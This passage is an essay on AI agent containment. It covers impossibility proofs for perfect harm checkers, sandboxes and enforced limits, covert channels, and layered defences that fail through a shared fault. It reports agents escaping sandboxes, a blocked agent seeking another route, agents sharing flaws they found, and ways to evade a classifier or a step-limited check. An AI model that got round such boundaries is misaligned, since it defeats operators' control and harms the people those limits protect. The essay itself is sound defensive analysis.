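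Their proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker that always gave the right answer. For any program T and input I, one could write another program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I, cut off from the outside world
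    then do something harmful
```

HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops, so a perfect checker could be used to find out whether T stops by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. This would work for every T. Turing proved that no method can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no single procedure can contain it. *On Controllability of AI* argues that powerful AI can't be contained, but notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

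*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), mainly objects that engineers can often prove things about a particular program, especially one written to be predictable, even if no procedure works for every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

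That last suggestion doesn't help much with a coding agent, which constantly writes and runs new programs. A better reply for such agents is that a boundary is allowed to block safe actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose the harmful step in HaltHarm is a connection to a stranger's server. The sandbox lets T run up to its time limit and blocks the connection if the program tries to make it, without determining whether T stops. It would also block a harmless connection to the same server.

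The same reply applies to an example in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026). The paper invokes Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do, and observes that no analysis can decide for every agent whether it "stays within its refund limit". But a payment service can enforce the limit without analysing the agent. If L is the limit, s is the total already refunded and r is the new request, the service pays only if

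s + r ≤ L

If the limit is $500 and $450 has already been refunded, the service refuses a request for another $80, even if the customer deserves the money. Total refunds can't exceed $500, whatever the agent's program does. The paper objects that monitors often detect damage only after it has happened, but this check runs before the payment.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states the general principle. Let P be all the safe programs, O the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs it does admit. The gatekeeper needs

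O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper must admit every program in O, the set it is obliged to admit, and no unsafe program. Alfonseca and colleagues in effect require A, the set it admits, to equal P, the set of all safe programs, which no gatekeeper can achieve for every program. If O is smaller than P, the gatekeeper may be able to choose an A that it can check. Linux does this with eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel. Its verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe.

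A perfect checker is impractical, even though real computers have finite memory and a checker could in theory examine every state a program might reach. A program with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Pérez-Acle proves that the work needed to judge every program correctly can grow as fast as the number of states.

His results also support using sandboxes rather than tools that judge code by reading it. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for all T steps. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. The auto-mode classifier is one of these faster checkers, so some errors are unavoidable however well Anthropic trains it.

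Difficult cases may be rare among programs chosen at random. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each one for 128 steps caught every program he could establish was unsafe. But an attacker doesn't choose programs at random, and could write one that waits more than 128 steps before doing anything unsafe.

A sandbox can detect a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, but a program may leak information without attempting one. Pérez-Acle proves that, in his model, no procedure can confirm every program that keeps a secret or every program that reveals one. This fits Lampson's view that only complete isolation closes every covert channel.

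The other problem is that no fixed list of operations covers every harm. Dana's policy would let through a change that makes the login module accept any password, so somebody still has to read the change. The impossibility proof rules out only a gatekeeper that admits every safe program and stops every harmful one. It doesn't show that containment is useless, but operators have to choose which useful actions to give up.

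### What independent layers add

Since any one boundary may fail, Horatau and OpenAI both recommend several. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers, such as a sandbox, a network filter and a check at the receiving service, and each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is once in a million runs. Now suppose one shared fault, such as a stolen administrator password that works on all three, disables them together once in 1,000 runs. The probability becomes

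0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

The shared fault makes joint failure about 1,000 times more likely. Over 20,000 runs, the operator should expect about 20 joint failures, whereas independent layers would have about a 2% chance of even one.

Adding a fourth layer that fails once in 100 runs would barely change this result if the same password also opened it. Halving the rate of the shared fault would nearly halve the total. An operator who already has several layers may therefore gain more by looking for faults they share than by buying another layer.

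In the Anthropic incidents, the shared fault was a misunderstanding that left the internet connection open and put a false statement in the prompt, so the network boundary and the model's own caution both failed.

OpenAI's repairs follow the same logic. Its technical report lists confined execution, automated testing, monitoring and model alignment as separate lines of work. The company's two layers of network limits are independent only if different credentials control them. Otherwise, an attacker who steals one administrator account could switch off both.

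Layers that work in different ways are less likely to share a fault. For example, a bug in a network filter wouldn't normally affect an audit of the model. An Anthropic essay on "putting up bumpers" recommends many "largely-independent lines of defense", including audits of a model's internal workings, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. "Largely" is a sensible qualifier, because the same staff may run several of these defences and the same model may help with more than one.

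The calculation also treats failures as random, which is more accurate for broken disks than for security flaws. An agent that finds a flaw can use it on every run until somebody fixes it, and OpenAI's agents told one another what they had found. If one of the three layers has a known way through, all three fail together once in 10,000 runs instead of once in a million. Layering therefore depends partly on quick repair. Monitoring adds a layer only if somebody acts on the alarm, but on 27 June OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

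### Trained restraint and enforced limits

Developers can also train agents not to cross boundaries. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. But according to Exame, Anthropic also says in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and that a blocked agent may try another route.

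These positions are compatible. Training changes how often an agent does something harmful, while the principle about security controls concerns what an operator can assume. A low average rate does not guarantee safety against an attacker who searches for a prompt that works. In Siren, written rules made every model reach outside its sandbox less often, but one still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

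Tests can also miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

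Training is most valuable where boundaries can't help. Dana's agent is allowed to edit the login module, so whether it writes a sound fix or a dangerous one depends partly on its judgement. A well-trained agent would also test the boundary less often, so staff would have fewer alarms to investigate.

Training can also make boundaries harder to defend. OpenAI says persistence helps long-running models solve difficult problems but gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Horatau likewise blames part of the Hugging Face incident on agents that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and then given tasks they couldn't complete.

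The two approaches conflict when an operator treats better behaviour as a reason to remove limits. Suppose an agent causes a serious failure once in 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10 a task. Training then cuts the failure rate to once in 10,000 tasks, which would lower the expected loss to $1 a task if nothing else changed. But the operator responds by giving the agent access to a system where a failure would cost $500,000. The expected loss rises to $50 a task, even though the agent fails a tenth as often.

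These figures are invented. The wider access might still be worth having if it saved more than the $49 per task it adds to the expected loss. But the operator would be relying on an estimate of the failure rate, which a successful attacker could make irrelevant. It is safer to base access on what a hijacked agent could do with it, and to count the benefits of training separately.
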